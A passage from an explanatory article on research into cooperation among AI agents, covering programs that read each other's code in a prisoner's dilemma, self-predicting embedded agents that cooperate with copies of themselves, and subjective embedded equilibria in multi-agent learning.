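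The study provides only limited evidence that reading code led to cooperation. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage, and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler and more like tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. That strategy can sustain cooperation in a repeated game even if neither program reads the other's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner note that the models may have learned about such strategies from their training data, and that real agents would rarely be so transparent to each other.

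### Agents that predict themselves

Reinforcement learning usually treats an agent as separate from the environment it predicts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proposes agents that also predict their own actions. Such an agent learns by updating hypotheses about a whole "universe" that includes itself, so evidence about its own behaviour can change its predictions about similar agents. If it also treats the action it is considering as evidence, it will cooperate with an exact copy.

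The main theorem concerns agents whose hypotheses include the true universe. Their predictions about what actually happens converge to the truth, and when several of them interact, they eventually come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions are related to the others'. The theorem does not guarantee the stronger embedded equilibrium, in which those beliefs reflect how similar the agents really are.

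Requiring an agent to consider the true universe is demanding, because that universe contains other agents who are making predictions about the first agent. The paper meets this requirement by using idealised agents that consider every computable universe and give more weight to simpler ones. A universe with similar agents takes less information to describe than one with unrelated agents, so these agents expect some similarity from the start.

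Accurate predictions don't guarantee cooperation. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) proves that if learning agents perfectly predict the data their own behaviour generates, they are in a configuration consistent with a subjective embedded equilibrium. But the definition of this equilibrium doesn't require them to be right about actions they never take. Copies that always defect can therefore predict each other as accurately as copies that always cooperate, as with players who meet repeatedly. Which kind a developer gets depends on how training treated the actions the copies no longer take.
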